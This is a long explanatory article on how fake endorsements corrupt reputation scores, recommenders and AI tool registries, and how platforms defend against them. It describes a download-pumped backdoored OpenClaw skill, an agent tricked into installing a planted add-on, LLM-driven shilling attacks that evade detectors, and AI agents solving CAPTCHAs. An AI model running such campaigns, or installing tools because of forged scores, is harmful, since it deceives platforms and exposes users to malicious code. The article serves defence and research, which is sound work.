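# Defending AI reputation and feedback signals against coordinated fake endorsements

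## Endorsements, reputation scores and fake accounts

Online shops, app stores, search engines and AI services rank items and accounts by counting endorsements, meaning any recorded act in their favour, such as a vote, star, link, review, download, payment or thumbs-up. Early in 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on with a deliberately harmless backdoor for the AI assistant Clawdbot (since renamed OpenClaw) and faked more than 4,000 downloads of it. The fake downloads put the add-on at the top of the download chart in ClawHub, the assistant's public registry, and developers in seven countries downloaded it, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*.

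A registry that ranks by downloads is a simple reputation system, which turns many endorsements and complaints into a score or ranking that others rely on. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues explained in *Reputation Systems* (2000) why strangers need one. People who trade repeatedly learn about each other and have a reason to behave, since either can retaliate next time. Strangers who trade only once have no shared history and no chance to retaliate later. If buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, they refuse to pay full price and the good sellers leave, which the economist George Akerlof called the "market for lemons". Published ratings restore some of the incentive to behave, provided that participants stay long enough to care about later dealings, that somebody records and publishes feedback, and that people use it when deciding whom to trust. Because people rely on the scores,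 attackers have a reason to use disposable accounts, which undermine the expectation of later dealings, and forged endorsements, which corrupt the record.

Resnick and colleagues acknowledged that reputation systems should fail in theory, because raters gain little from rating and sellers gain a good deal from cheating, but they thought the systems worked reasonably well. Their main evidence, from 2000, was the high rate of successful trades on the auction site eBay, which eBay itself credited to its ratings.

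### From account to action

eBay's ratings, as they worked then, make the path of a single endorsement easy to follow. It begins with an account: a buyer registers a screen name, which may be a pseudonym. At many sites the same person can register again under another name and so shed a bad record, a move that Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, call whitewashing. Resnick and colleagues drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this. Where names are cheap, everyone should distrust newcomers until they have paid their dues, through an entry fee or through worse prices, and honest newcomers pay along with the rest.

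The account is then used to endorse others. After a trade, for example, the buyer rates the seller 1, 0 or −1 and may add a comment. Each rating requires a completed trade, which makes forgery harder, but a ring of sellers can still trade among themselves and praise one another. Hoffman and colleagues point out that systems that require no proof of an interaction are particularly exposed. ClawHub had so few checks that O'Reilly did not need a second account, because it counted repeated downloads by the same person.

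Next the site combines the endorsements into a score. eBay displayed positives minus negatives, while Amazon displayed an average. Neither number reflects whether the ratings came from trivial sales or the raters' own reputations. Hoffman and colleagues separate the scoring rule from the software that computes it and the way the result is distributed, and they argue that the rule limits how well the whole system can resist attack. If an attacker can succeed while following the rule, good engineering in the other two parts cannot prevent it.

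Finally, a person or system acts on the score. On eBay, buyers did so, and studies of coin and computer-chip auctions found that sellers with strong ratings earned higher prices. Elsewhere, a ranking algorithm may move the item up the page, a training run may adjust a language model towards the answers that users liked, or an AI agent may install the tool. These actions can also add to the record behind the score. O'Reilly's fake downloads attracted real ones, which also counted, so deleting the fakes afterwards would not have returned the add-on to where it started.

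### Sybil accounts and Douceur's argument

A Sybil account is one of several accounts that the same person or group secretly runs. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur on peer-to-peer networks, makes the classic argument that such accounts are hard to keep out. In these networks, strangers' computers store or process data for one another. Users guard against a bad machine by giving the same job to several, but this doesn't work if they are all the same machine under different names.

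Douceur assumes conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and no participant has the computing power to break standard cryptography. Machines communicate only through messages, because a direct cable between two of them would be a form of outside identification. Each participant appears under an identity, such as the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Participants can't steal each other's identities, but they can create new ones for themselves. Cryptography therefore lets a machine verify that it is dealing with the same party as before, but not that two identities belong to different parties.

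A machine can get information about an unknown party from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other parties it has already accepted. Douceur examines how well the last two work without a trusted agency.

A direct test must use a task that one participant could not perform for two identities at once, such as replying within a short window, storing a large block of random data or solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the test must admit can pass as ⌊ρ⌋ participants (ρ rounded down). A test mild enough for an old laptop therefore lets a machine fifty times as powerful pass as fifty participants. All identities must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same hardware for each test and create an unlimited number of false identities. Storage tests partly avoid this problem, because the system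 can keep asking each identity for pieces of the data it was told to store, but they take up most of every honest participant's disk.

Vouching does not fix this. If a machine accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for, attackers who hold q accepted identities can vouch for as many fake ones as they like. With q = 5, five colluding machines can do this, and so can a single machine with six times the resources of the weakest. Even a weak attacker gains if honest machines run their tests at different times, because it can present one identity to one group of q machines and another identity to the next group. Among |C| honest machines, it ends up with ⌊|C|/q⌋ accepted identities, or 100 for 1,000 machines and q = 10. A network that could tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile participant in 300.

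According to Douceur, a system without an authority can guarantee that its participants are distinct only if all participants have nearly identical resources, they all test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty machines in the entire system. He argues that a large-scale system can't justifiably assume these conditions or achieve them in practice.

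The proof applies to networks without a central authority, but most sites where people leave ratings have an owner. eBay or ClawHub could act as that authority by checking identity documents, so the theorem does not make Sybil accounts unavoidable there. It does imply that if the owner skips this check, neither cryptography nor users vouching for one another can provide the same guarantee. A platform may still guess well, from timing or habits, which accounts are controlled by the same person. Many systems rely on an outside authority without their designers realising it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified each computer partly by its internet address, and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. A privacy extension to the addressing standard threatened to remove that protection without any change to the storage software.

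### What attackers want and what they can spend

If no free test separates accounts from people, a score's protection depends in practice on its manipulation cost, which is the least an attacker must spend, in money, accounts or actions, to move the score by a stated amount. Suppose a score is a simple count of endorsements, and each account may endorse an item once. If an account costs *a* and an endorsement costs *e*, raising the count by *k* costs *k*(*a* + *e*). An attacker who reuses the same accounts on *m* items reduces the cost per item to *k*(*a*/*m* + *e*). A fee per account therefore deters a one-off cheat more than it deters a business that sells endorsements in bulk. In O'Reilly's case, both *a* and *e* were close to zero.

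How much money is worth spending on an attack depends on its aim. A promotion attack raises the standing of a chosen target, often the attacker's own product, and a demotion attack lowers a rival's. A designer can prevent false complaints by accepting only positive feedback, but Hoffman and colleagues observe that honest users then can't warn others about a product promoted by fraud. Some attackers only want to make the whole signal useless. Hoffman and colleagues discuss this mainly as denial of service, in which the attacker stops the system from computing or delivering scores. Flooding the record with noise can have much the same effect while the system keeps running, because buyers who no longer believe any rating are again unable to tell good products from bad, as in Akerlof's market.

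The most obvious resource is accounts, which attackers can buy. Small firms have sold "reputation boosting" as an ordinary service to merchants on Taobao, the Chinese retail platform. Attackers who know the scoring rule may need neither accounts nor money. *Download pumping*, an analysis by the security vendor Tenable, describes attackers who noticed that mirrors and scanning bots automatically download every new version of a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Each version brought 100 to 150 such downloads, so the attackers published hundreds of versions and pushed one package past 50,000 downloads in three days without any fake downloaders. The long release history also made the package look well maintained.

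Patient attackers are harder to deter. Hoffman and colleagues describe participants who behave honestly until they have a good reputation and then use it to commit fraud. A score that weights old and new conduct equally helps these participants, because a long clean history outweighs the first complaints.

### Campaigns, enthusiasts and organised supporters

In a coordinated campaign, many accounts endorse something under one plan while appearing independent. Suppose a programmer releases a free tool and 500 accounts star it within a day. Perhaps 500 people read about it in the same newsletter and liked it, in which case their enthusiasm is honest and has a common cause, but nobody planned it. Perhaps the programmer openly asked existing users for stars and they agreed, in which case there was a plan, but the supporters are real and the opinions are theirs. Or perhaps the programmer paid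 a firm that runs 500 accounts, and only this is a coordinated campaign in the full sense. In all three cases, the site's database may show the same 500 accounts starring one tool within a day.

Platforms have tried to draw the line at fake accounts. Facebook's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which EU DisinfoLab (2021) reproduces, covers a network that "centrally relies on fake accounts to mislead" people about who is behind it. The firm with 500 accounts meets this definition. Real people who endorse for pay or on instruction fit it less easily, and they are common. Researchers writing for Good Authority reviewed some 20,000 accounts from political campaigns that simulated grass-roots support. They counted an account as a bot if it regularly posted more than 50 tweets a day, and found that bots made up between 0 and 18 per cent of the accounts, depending on the campaign.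 That threshold misses quiet bots, so the true share may be higher, but a defence that looks only for automation would still miss many of these accounts. King's College London's *Orchestrated crowds* proposes a continuum instead of a category, which includes loyal, genuine supporters who become part of an orchestrated campaign.

Moderators can just as easily make the opposite error and mistake genuine activity for a campaign. IFTAS's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour (CIB)*, guidance for moderators of independent social networks, notes that this happens with grass-roots activity, since people with shared interests naturally amplify the same topics. It advises looking for deceptive intent and for patterns across the network. But intent isn't recorded in the data, and searching for the patterns takes a lot of computation. Hoffman and colleagues note that finding a group of colluders who deal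 almost exclusively with one another amounts to finding a clique in a graph, a problem for which only heuristic methods are practical at scale. If the colluders behave normally except when they attack one victim, their complaints may look exactly like deserved ones.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is hard to police partly because the concept is imprecise. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), says that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree", and expects people on all sides to exploit the ambiguity. Enforcement has been correspondingly uneven. The Social Science Research Council describes platforms that removed accounts belonging to an organised political effort after a newspaper exposed it, but had responded differently, or not at all, to similar efforts.

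To score endorsements, a platform often needs to consider only whether they are independent, which is a narrower question than whether they are authentic. People are impressed by 500 endorsements because they assume 500 separate judgements. If one newsletter or organiser prompted them all, the count overstates the evidence even when every supporter is sincere. The platform can give such endorsements less weight without accusing anyone of fraud, but to ban an account it has to judge whether the account is deceptive.

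### Where AI systems rely on endorsements, and where defences act

On public leaderboards of AI models, visitors vote on which of two answers is better, and the votes determine each model's rating. Developers of language models collect users' judgements of answers, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and use this feedback signal to train later versions. AI agents choose tools and services partly by ratings and download counts. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, reports that when its researchers asked an agent to find an email and calendar add-on, the agent picked the one they had planted and cited its high score. This was a single demonstration, and the company also offers a protective plugin. Agents' exposure is still likely to grow, because Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect organisations' agents to deal increasingly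 with outside parties, including unknown ones.

Defences against fake endorsements work at different stages. When someone creates an account, a platform can require payment or effort, or evidence that each account belongs to a different person. When accounts endorse something, it can require proof of a real transaction and search for groups of accounts whose timing and targets are too similar. Most of the theory concerns how to calculate the score. Trust propagation computes an account's trust from the trust of those who vouch for it, starting from a few accounts that the operator already trusts. Robust aggregation uses scoring rules that limit how much a limited number of dishonest raters can change the result, and bridging favours items supported by people who usually disagree with one another. If a score is forged despite these defences, whoever acts on it can still check the item itself.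 For agent add-ons, Silverfort recommends verifying who published the code and scanning the files before installation, however many downloads the registry displays.

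## How fake endorsements lower a target

An attacker can lower a target's standing in three ways. The most direct is to complain about the target through low ratings or false reports. In displacement, the attacker endorses the target's rivals until they outrank it. In framing, the attacker gives the target conspicuous fake endorsements so that the platform punishes it for cheating. A platform that looks only for false complaints will miss displacement and framing, because both use only praise.

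### False complaints and displacement

Suppose a target has 100 ratings: 60 fives, 30 fours and 10 threes. Their total is 300 + 120 + 30 = 450, so the mean is 4.5. A rival has 100 ratings with a total of 440, so its mean is 4.4. If an item has *n* ratings with mean *m*, their total is *nm*, and adding *k* ratings of value *v* changes the mean to (*nm* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*).

To push the target's average below the rival's with *k* one-star ratings, the attacker needs (450 + *k*)/(100 + *k*) < 4.4, which simplifies to *k* > 10/3.4, or about 2.94. Three one-star ratings are enough, lowering the average to 453/103, or about 4.398. Two would leave it at about 4.43, still above the rival's.

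To lift the rival instead, the attacker must add *k* five-star ratings such that (440 + 5*k*)/(100 + *k*) > 4.5. That gives 0.5*k* > 10, so *k* must exceed 20. Twenty ratings tie the two, and the twenty-first puts the rival ahead at 545/121, or about 4.504. The target still has its original 100 ratings and its mean of 4.5.

Displacing the target with five-star ratings for its rival takes seven times as many ratings here as lowering the target with one-star ratings, because both items score near the top of the scale. A one-star rating is 3.4 points below the level the target must fall under, while a five-star rating is only half a point above the level the rival must beat. The attacker needs more ratings of either kind when the items have more ratings. If each item had 1,000, the attacker would need 30 one-star ratings or 201 five-star ratings.

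Displacement also lowers a target's rank slowly, because each rival that the attacker lifts above the target moves it down only one place. Pushing the top item off a page of ten means lifting ten others above it. By contrast, three one-star ratings immediately drop the target below every competitor rated 4.4 or better.

The extra expense hides the attack from the target's owner, who can inspect every rating on the target's own page and find nothing wrong because the forgeries are on a rival's page. If the attacker owns the rival product, the promotion alone was probably worth the money. Sites that count only positive acts, such as stars or downloads, prevent attackers from giving low ratings, but attackers can still lower a target by endorsing its rivals. Refusing negative feedback, which Hoffman and colleagues discussed as a cure for false complaints, therefore doesn't prevent this kind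 of displacement.

Direct attacks can harm a target without lowering its average rating. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* relays a seller's claim that a competitor targeted him for two weeks because he charged less. He says a few buyer accounts placed orders, asked for refunds and left one-star feedback. The orders went to different addresses, and he believes the competitor was forwarding his goods to its own customers, which would have paid for part of the sabotage. The same accounts then reported his goods as counterfeit, a complaint that obliges a seller to produce documents whatever his rating. His account is unverified, and he inferred who was behind the attack. It still illustrates why false reports can be more dangerous than low ratings, since a single authenticity complaint can put a whole listing in question, whereas three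 bad ratings among a hundred lower its ranking by a place or two.

Attackers can buy the praise that displacement requires. Amazon (2024) described a network of more than 20 websites, operating in the United States, China and Europe, that promised shoppers a full refund in exchange for a fake five-star review. The shopper does buy the product, so a rule that only buyers may review does not stop the trade. A seller who funds the refund gets the purchase price back as revenue, minus Amazon's fees, so each review costs the seller roughly the goods, the fees and whatever the broker charges. An attacker who wants to lift a stranger's product has to pay the full price each time, so displacement costs least for sellers who promote their own products.

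### How a fake profile gains influence over recommendations

A plain average gives every rating the same weight, but a recommender system predicts what each person will like, and the weight of a rating depends on who gave it. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from the behaviour of others. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *IndirectAD* that the platform keeps a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. A user-based method finds people whose rows resemble yours and recommends what they liked, while an item-based method recommends items whose columns resemble those of items you liked.

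A shilling attack adds fake rows to this matrix. In a simple user-based system, the predicted rating is a weighted average, Σ*sr*/Σ*s*, where *r* is a neighbour's rating of the item and *s* is that neighbour's similarity to the person. Suppose three real neighbours, each with similarity 0.6, gave a film 4, so the prediction is 4. A fake account with similarity 0.1 that gives the film 1 lowers the prediction only to 7.3/1.9, or 3.84. If the fake account copies the person's other ratings closely enough to reach a similarity of 0.9, the prediction falls to 8.1/2.7, or 3. Imitation gives the same hostile rating more weight, and it also makes the account look like an ordinary user's.

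Most of the ratings in a fake profile are for items other than the target. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the items in a profile into the target, "selected" items that the attacker chooses for a purpose, and "filler" items that make the account look normal. The classic attacks differ mainly in how they choose and rate the selected and filler items. Any attack that gives the target the lowest rating is a nuke attack, and any that gives it the highest is a push attack.

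| Profile | Rating of the target | Ratings of other items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Highest or lowest | Random items, rated around the mean of all ratings in the system |
| Average | Highest or lowest | Random items, each rated around its own mean |
| Bandwagon | Highest | The most popular items at the top rating, plus random filler |
| Reverse bandwagon | Lowest | Widely disliked items at low ratings, plus random filler |
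| Love/hate | Lowest | Random filler at the top rating |

The random attack requires almost no knowledge of the system. The average attack requires the mean rating of every filler item, which many shops publish, and it makes each fake account match typical opinion on everything except the target. In a bandwagon attack, each fake account gives high ratings to the most popular items. Nearly everybody has rated those items, so the account has rated the same items as many real users.

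Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* that these recipes work mainly on older systems, such as user-based ones, and transfer poorly to others. They also note that the resulting profiles are so similar that detectors easily find them.

Newer systems that use matrix factorisation are vulnerable in a different way. They give each user *u* and each item *i* a short list of numbers, and predict the rating as the dot product of the two lists, **u**ᵤ · **v**ᵢ. Training adjusts all the lists to make the squared errors small. Since the target's list **v**ᵢ has to fit every account that rated the target, a fake account can change the prediction for people who share none of its tastes. Squaring also gives large errors disproportionate weight. If the system expects 4.5 and a fake account gives 1, the squared error is 12.25,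 which is 49 times that of an honest rating that misses by half a point. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, replace the square with a function that gives less weight to large errors, an idea related to using medians instead of means. They tested it by injecting nuke attacks into MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 film ratings from 943 people.

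Researchers now rarely study nuke attacks, which aim to demote an item. Yang and colleagues explain that most work covers promotion for simplicity, since an attacker can demote an item by promoting others. Recent studies of fake profiles therefore provide evidence mainly about demotion by displacement, where other items are promoted above the target.

### Optimised and machine-written profiles

An optimised attack searches for the fake profiles that work best instead of following a recipe. Yang and colleagues write the search as a trade-off in which the attacker chooses profiles that minimise λ*L*₁ + (1 − λ)*L*₂. *L*₁ falls as more real users receive the target as a recommendation, *L*₂ falls as the fakes become harder to tell from real users, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker cannot see the platform's model, so he or she usually trains a substitute on public or partial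 data, optimises the profiles against it, and hopes they also work on the platform's model.

When the substitute resembles the real system, the effect can be large. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, attacked a recommender that also uses personal attributes such as age, gender and occupation. They copied real users' attributes into the fake accounts and generated ratings to match. On MovieLens 100K they added 50 fake users to the 943 real ones, about 5 per cent, with at most 36 ratings each. For the most successful of five target films, the share of users who had it in their top five recommendations rose from zero to between 52 and 61 per cent, depending on the version of the attack. A detector that looks for accounts similar to known fakes found at most a fifth of the fake users. But the attack failed against recommenders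 that used ratings alone, and had almost no effect on one that handled the attributes differently.

On a site with millions of users, 5 per cent is a lot of fake accounts. Mao and colleagues tested much smaller shares, 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, on four public datasets: Amazon books, Amazon arts supplies, Steam games and MovieLens 1M film ratings. Their method, IndirectAD, uses an intermediate "trigger" item that the intended audience is already inclined to like. The fake accounts make the trigger more popular and also interact with the target, so the system learns to associate the two and recommends the target to users whose tastes match the trigger.

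On Amazon books, with 0.1 per cent fake users, the target went from appearing in nobody's top 20 to appearing for 1.14 per cent of the intended audience, while an earlier attack of the same size achieved nothing. With 0.05 per cent fake users, the figure was 0.38 per cent. In the main comparison, every result for Amazon books is a multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests a test audience of about 1,050 people. If so, the ten fake accounts in the 0.1 per cent attack reached about twelve people. The attack still needs few accounts, and the same proportions on a large platform would mean many more people, but Mao and colleagues caution that results on public datasets do not show what would happen on a commercial platform, which checks registration and timing.

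Language models also removed the need for data about real users to imitate. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent people who would plausibly like the target. The model read a product description, made up a matching age, occupation, interests and reviewing habits, and then checked whether such a person would want the product. It picked a varied set of these invented users. Each one then browsed what the shop displayed, rated items in character and wrote reviews. Reviews of unrelated products mentioned features they shared with the target, so that a recommender reading the text would associate them with it.

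In recommenders that use only ratings, this attack raised the target's predicted rating by between a third of a star and a full star on three small Amazon datasets, with fake users equal to 5 per cent of the real ones. Its advantage over older attacks was modest. In one of these systems, it put the target in 18.9 per cent of users' top-ten lists on the books dataset, the same as a classic attack that rates the most popular items highly and everything else low. Every attack did far worse in recommenders that also use reviews, where this one's best result was 2.7 per cent. It improved more clearly on concealment, as two detectors did worse on its fake accounts than on those from any other attack in the comparison. People with few ratings were the easiest to influence, probably because the system had so little data about them.

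All these attacks fix their profiles in advance. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of fake accounts that adapts during the attack. A language model coordinates the group and assigns each account a role in each round. Some accounts test what the platform will accept, some rate ordinary items to look normal, some promote the target, and some do nothing. The coordinator tracks the target's rank in the lists shown to its own accounts and the fraction of their actions that seems to count. If that fraction falls without any warning from the platform, the coordinator treats the drop as a sign that the platform may be ignoring the accounts, and slows down. It also rests accounts that look suspicious and replaces them with cleaner ones.

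The researchers tested this on six datasets, drawn from MovieLens, Netflix, Amazon and the Chinese film site Douban. In one MovieLens test, an unpopular film rose from 0.18 to 4.0 per cent of users' top-ten lists. The best earlier attack reached 1.4 per cent with the same number of fake accounts. On Amazon data, the target rose from 0.04 to 1.6 per cent. The effect kept growing as the researchers raised the share of fake accounts from 0.5 to 3 per cent of all users. An ordinary attack took about 24 minutes of computing. Even when coordinated by Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough for a laptop, the attack had roughly half the effect it had with Claude Opus 4.5. Five detectors caught between 26 and 35 per cent of the fake accounts, compared with 57 to 92 per cent for three earlier attacks.

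That detection rate is odd. For one detector on MovieLens 100K, the published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if the test set held about as many fake accounts as real ones. In that case, the detector flagged about 58 per cent of the real users and 35 per cent of the fakes, which is worse than random guessing. Mao and colleagues and Wang and Du report the same pattern, with detectors usually rating a genuine user as more suspicious than a fake one. The fakes in these experiments looked more typical than real people do, so a defender who knew to look for excessive normality could have treated the accounts with the lowest suspicion scores as the likely fakes. A real platform might not know this in time, especially if the attacker adjusts.

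The hit rates overstate the danger of demotion to any particular competitor. A promoted item that enters a top-ten list pushes out one item, normally the one in tenth place. A competitor in second place would drop to third at worst. An item that reaches 4 per cent of lists can harm a given competitor in at most 4 per cent of lists. To push a well-placed competitor off the list, the attacker has to promote several items to the same people. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that recommendation quality for ordinary users hardly changed during their attack. A platform that monitors only overall accuracy would have no reason to investigate, and the displaced seller would see only a drop in customers.

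### Framing

Framing works only if the platform notices the fake endorsements, whereas displacement depends on them passing as real. According to *Prime and Punishment* (2018), by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, a rival framed Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. One morning Plansky found 16 new five-star reviews on a product that normally received about one a day, and many of them described a different scope. He reported them to Amazon, and most disappeared within days. Two weeks later Amazon suspended him for manipulating reviews.

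The same tactic has been used with web links, which search engines count as endorsements of the page they point to. In 2012, members of Traffic Planet, a forum for search marketers, said they had pointed large numbers of spam links at the website of Dan Thies, a consultant who had publicly praised Google's action against link spam. They reported that the site then fell in Google's results. Their account does not prove that the links caused the fall, because Google was changing how it treated links that same spring. Outsiders can rarely prove what caused a fall because they can see a site's ranking but not the reasons for it.

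Someone can frame a competitor by buying it fake endorsements that are meant to be detected. They can use the cheapest fakes available and have them all arrive overnight, without paying extra for the old accounts, varied wording and natural pace that promoting a product requires. Better detection raises the cost of promotion, but it also makes framing more reliable.

### Ignoring suspect endorsements or penalising whoever they favour

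A platform that finds fake endorsements can simply ignore them, or it can also penalise the item they favour. A calculation shows how this choice changes what attackers do. Suppose the platform recognises a batch of fakes 80 per cent of the time, and a batch costs $100. A seller who buys one for its own product gains $1,000 if the platform misses it and loses $2,000 if the platform penalises the product. A competitor who buys one to frame the seller gains $500 if the seller is penalised, but loses $200 in sales if the fakes go unnoticed and help the seller instead.

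| Platform's response | Expected profit from cheating | Expected profit from framing |
|---|---|---|
| Discount the fakes | 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = $100 | −0.2 × 200 − 100 = −$140 |
| Penalise the item as well | 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 2,000 − 100 = −$1,500 | 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 200 − 100 = $260 |

The figures are invented, but the same strategies would be profitable over a wide range of values. Discounting makes it pointless to frame a rival, but cheating is still worth trying because a cheat who fails loses only the price of the fakes. Penalties deter cheating but make framing profitable. If the platform improves its detector to recognise 95 per cent of fakes, cheating loses $50 even under discounting, while the profit from framing under penalties rises to $365. A platform therefore has less reason to punish whoever the fakes favour as it gets better at detecting them.

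Google has tried both penalizing sites for manipulative links and discounting the links themselves. Its Penguin update of 2012 lowered the ranking of sites that appeared to benefit from such links. Later that year it introduced a tool that let site owners disavow links they did not want counted. When Google made Penguin part of its core ranking system in 2016, it announced that the algorithm would now devalue the spam instead of lowering the whole site. It kept manual penalties, which a human reviewer can impose on a site with a pattern of artificial links, and has told owners that most of them don't need the disavow tool. Because Google routinely discounts the links instead of punishing the site, people are encouraged to keep buying them in the hope that some will count. Someone could also still frame a site by buying links to it, since a reviewer can't see who bought them. Disavowing the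 links helps a little, because the owner gives up any benefit from them, but it puts the work on the victim. Reporting the links does not always protect the person who reports them either, as Plansky found.

Discounting suspected fakes can itself lower the target's score, because filters make mistakes. In the worked example above, suppose a burst of fake fives leads the platform to remove the fakes along with *z* of the target's 60 genuine fives. The mean becomes (450 − 5*z*)/(100 − *z*), which falls below the rival's 4.4 once *z* exceeds 16.7. Losing 17 honest ratings would demote the target, just as three one-star ratings from an enemy would. An attacker could try to cause this with fakes that resemble the target's real supporters. Archimbaud and colleagues warn that standard methods for removing outliers may discard a whole category of extreme ratings, such as all the ones or all the fives.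 They also cite research which found that removing suspected fakes before making recommendations can have lasting ill effects. They prefer to keep the ratings and limit their influence.

Platforms can also penalize someone other than the seller. Closing the accounts that gave the fake endorsements makes the attacker pay for new ones, whatever the purpose of the attack. Acting against the brokers raises the price for everyone who buys fake endorsements, and Amazon reports that it took action against 58 "bad actors" in the United States in 2023, including 14 new lawsuits. A broker's payment records may also identify the customer. Platforms need that information to tell a seller who cheated from one who was framed, and they can't get it by analyzing the reviews.

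## Costly accounts and the detection of coordinated endorsers

A platform can make fake endorsements more expensive, or it can detect and discard them. Each method makes the other more effective. Closing a fake account costs its owner only the price of a replacement, so closures hurt more when accounts are expensive. Owners are also more tempted to reuse expensive accounts, which makes those accounts easier to detect.

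### Raising the price of an account or an action

In the cost formula given earlier, one fake endorsement costs *a*/*m* + *e*, where *a* is the price of an account, *m* is the number of items it endorses and *e* is the price of making each endorsement. The simplest barrier is to require a log-in. This barely raises *a*, because an email address costs almost nothing, but it gives the platform accounts that it can count, limit and close.

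Rate limits work by forcing an attacker to hold more accounts. If each account may act *r* times a day, an attacker who needs *k* actions within *D* days must hold at least *k*/(*rD*) accounts. For example, ten thousand actions in a week, at ten a day per account, require 143 accounts. Rate limits matter most where one account may act repeatedly, as on leaderboards of AI models. Where an account can endorse each item only once, the attacker already needs *k* accounts to give an item *k* endorsements, and a rate limit only slows the reuse of those accounts on other items.

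A refundable deposit can cost dishonest users more than honest ones. Suppose a site takes $5 from each new account and refunds it unless it closes the account for cheating. If the site catches half the fake accounts and wrongly closes 1 per cent of the honest ones, a fake account loses $2.50 on average and an honest one loses 5 cents. Both also lose the use of the money while the site holds it. The scheme's fairness depends on how accurately the site detects cheating. Five dollars is also a bigger obstacle to some honest newcomers than to a firm that sells endorsements.

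Most large platforms rely on phone verification instead. They text a code to a number, and the new user types it in. Sellers with banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracks these sellers' prices daily in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

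| Country of the number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

At the Amazon average, 500 accounts cost $60 to verify. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But those rules protect a platform only if it matters where an account comes from. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook and Instagram, where an account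 registered in one country can pass unnoticed in another. If a shop or code registry accepts any number in the world, its attackers can likewise buy wherever numbers are cheapest.

The advertised price understates the cost of a working account when verification sometimes fails. The Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts and succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 per cent with another. If sellers charge for failures, then at the US average of $0.26 a working account costs about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap but often carry data that identifies them as business lines, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks like any customer's. A platform can therefore raise attackers' costs by refusing virtual numbers,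 but this also hurts honest people who use them.

Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers used to verify accounts. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. After Russia banned third-party registrations, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers operating from Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries.

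### CAPTCHAs and artificial personas

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the squares of a photograph that contain a bus. Showing one at registration raises *a* slightly, and showing one at every vote does the same for *e*. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for $0.10 to $5 per thousand, or at most half a cent each. These services passed every defence that relied on a puzzle in tests on websites the researchers had built.

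Attackers may not even need to pay that. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, tested free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop against Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA. The models passed 92.6 per cent of 500 live sessions, each started in a fresh browser with no history. They solved only 58 per cent of one kind of puzzle and 43.5 per cent of the other, but a session can present several puzzles in a row, which presumably let them recover from mistakes.

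Harder puzzles also keep people out. Human participants solved 93.3 per cent of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test set for AI agents, so a site using them would turn away about one honest attempt in fifteen. In *HLL* (2026), Song, Su and colleagues gave ten kinds of puzzle to eight AI models that operated a web page themselves. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 per cent on uncluttered pages. They then repeated eight of the kinds while also checking whether the clicks and drags were consistent with someone working out the answer. Opus fell from 88 to 23.8 per cent, and the best model under these rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 45 per cent. Agents may also be too slow. According to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), models set to reason at length needed 16 to 77 minutes for one complex puzzle that people finish in under a minute. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these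 two tests, so the margins have probably shrunk. Neither defence affects an attacker who pays people to solve the puzzles, as some commercial services do.

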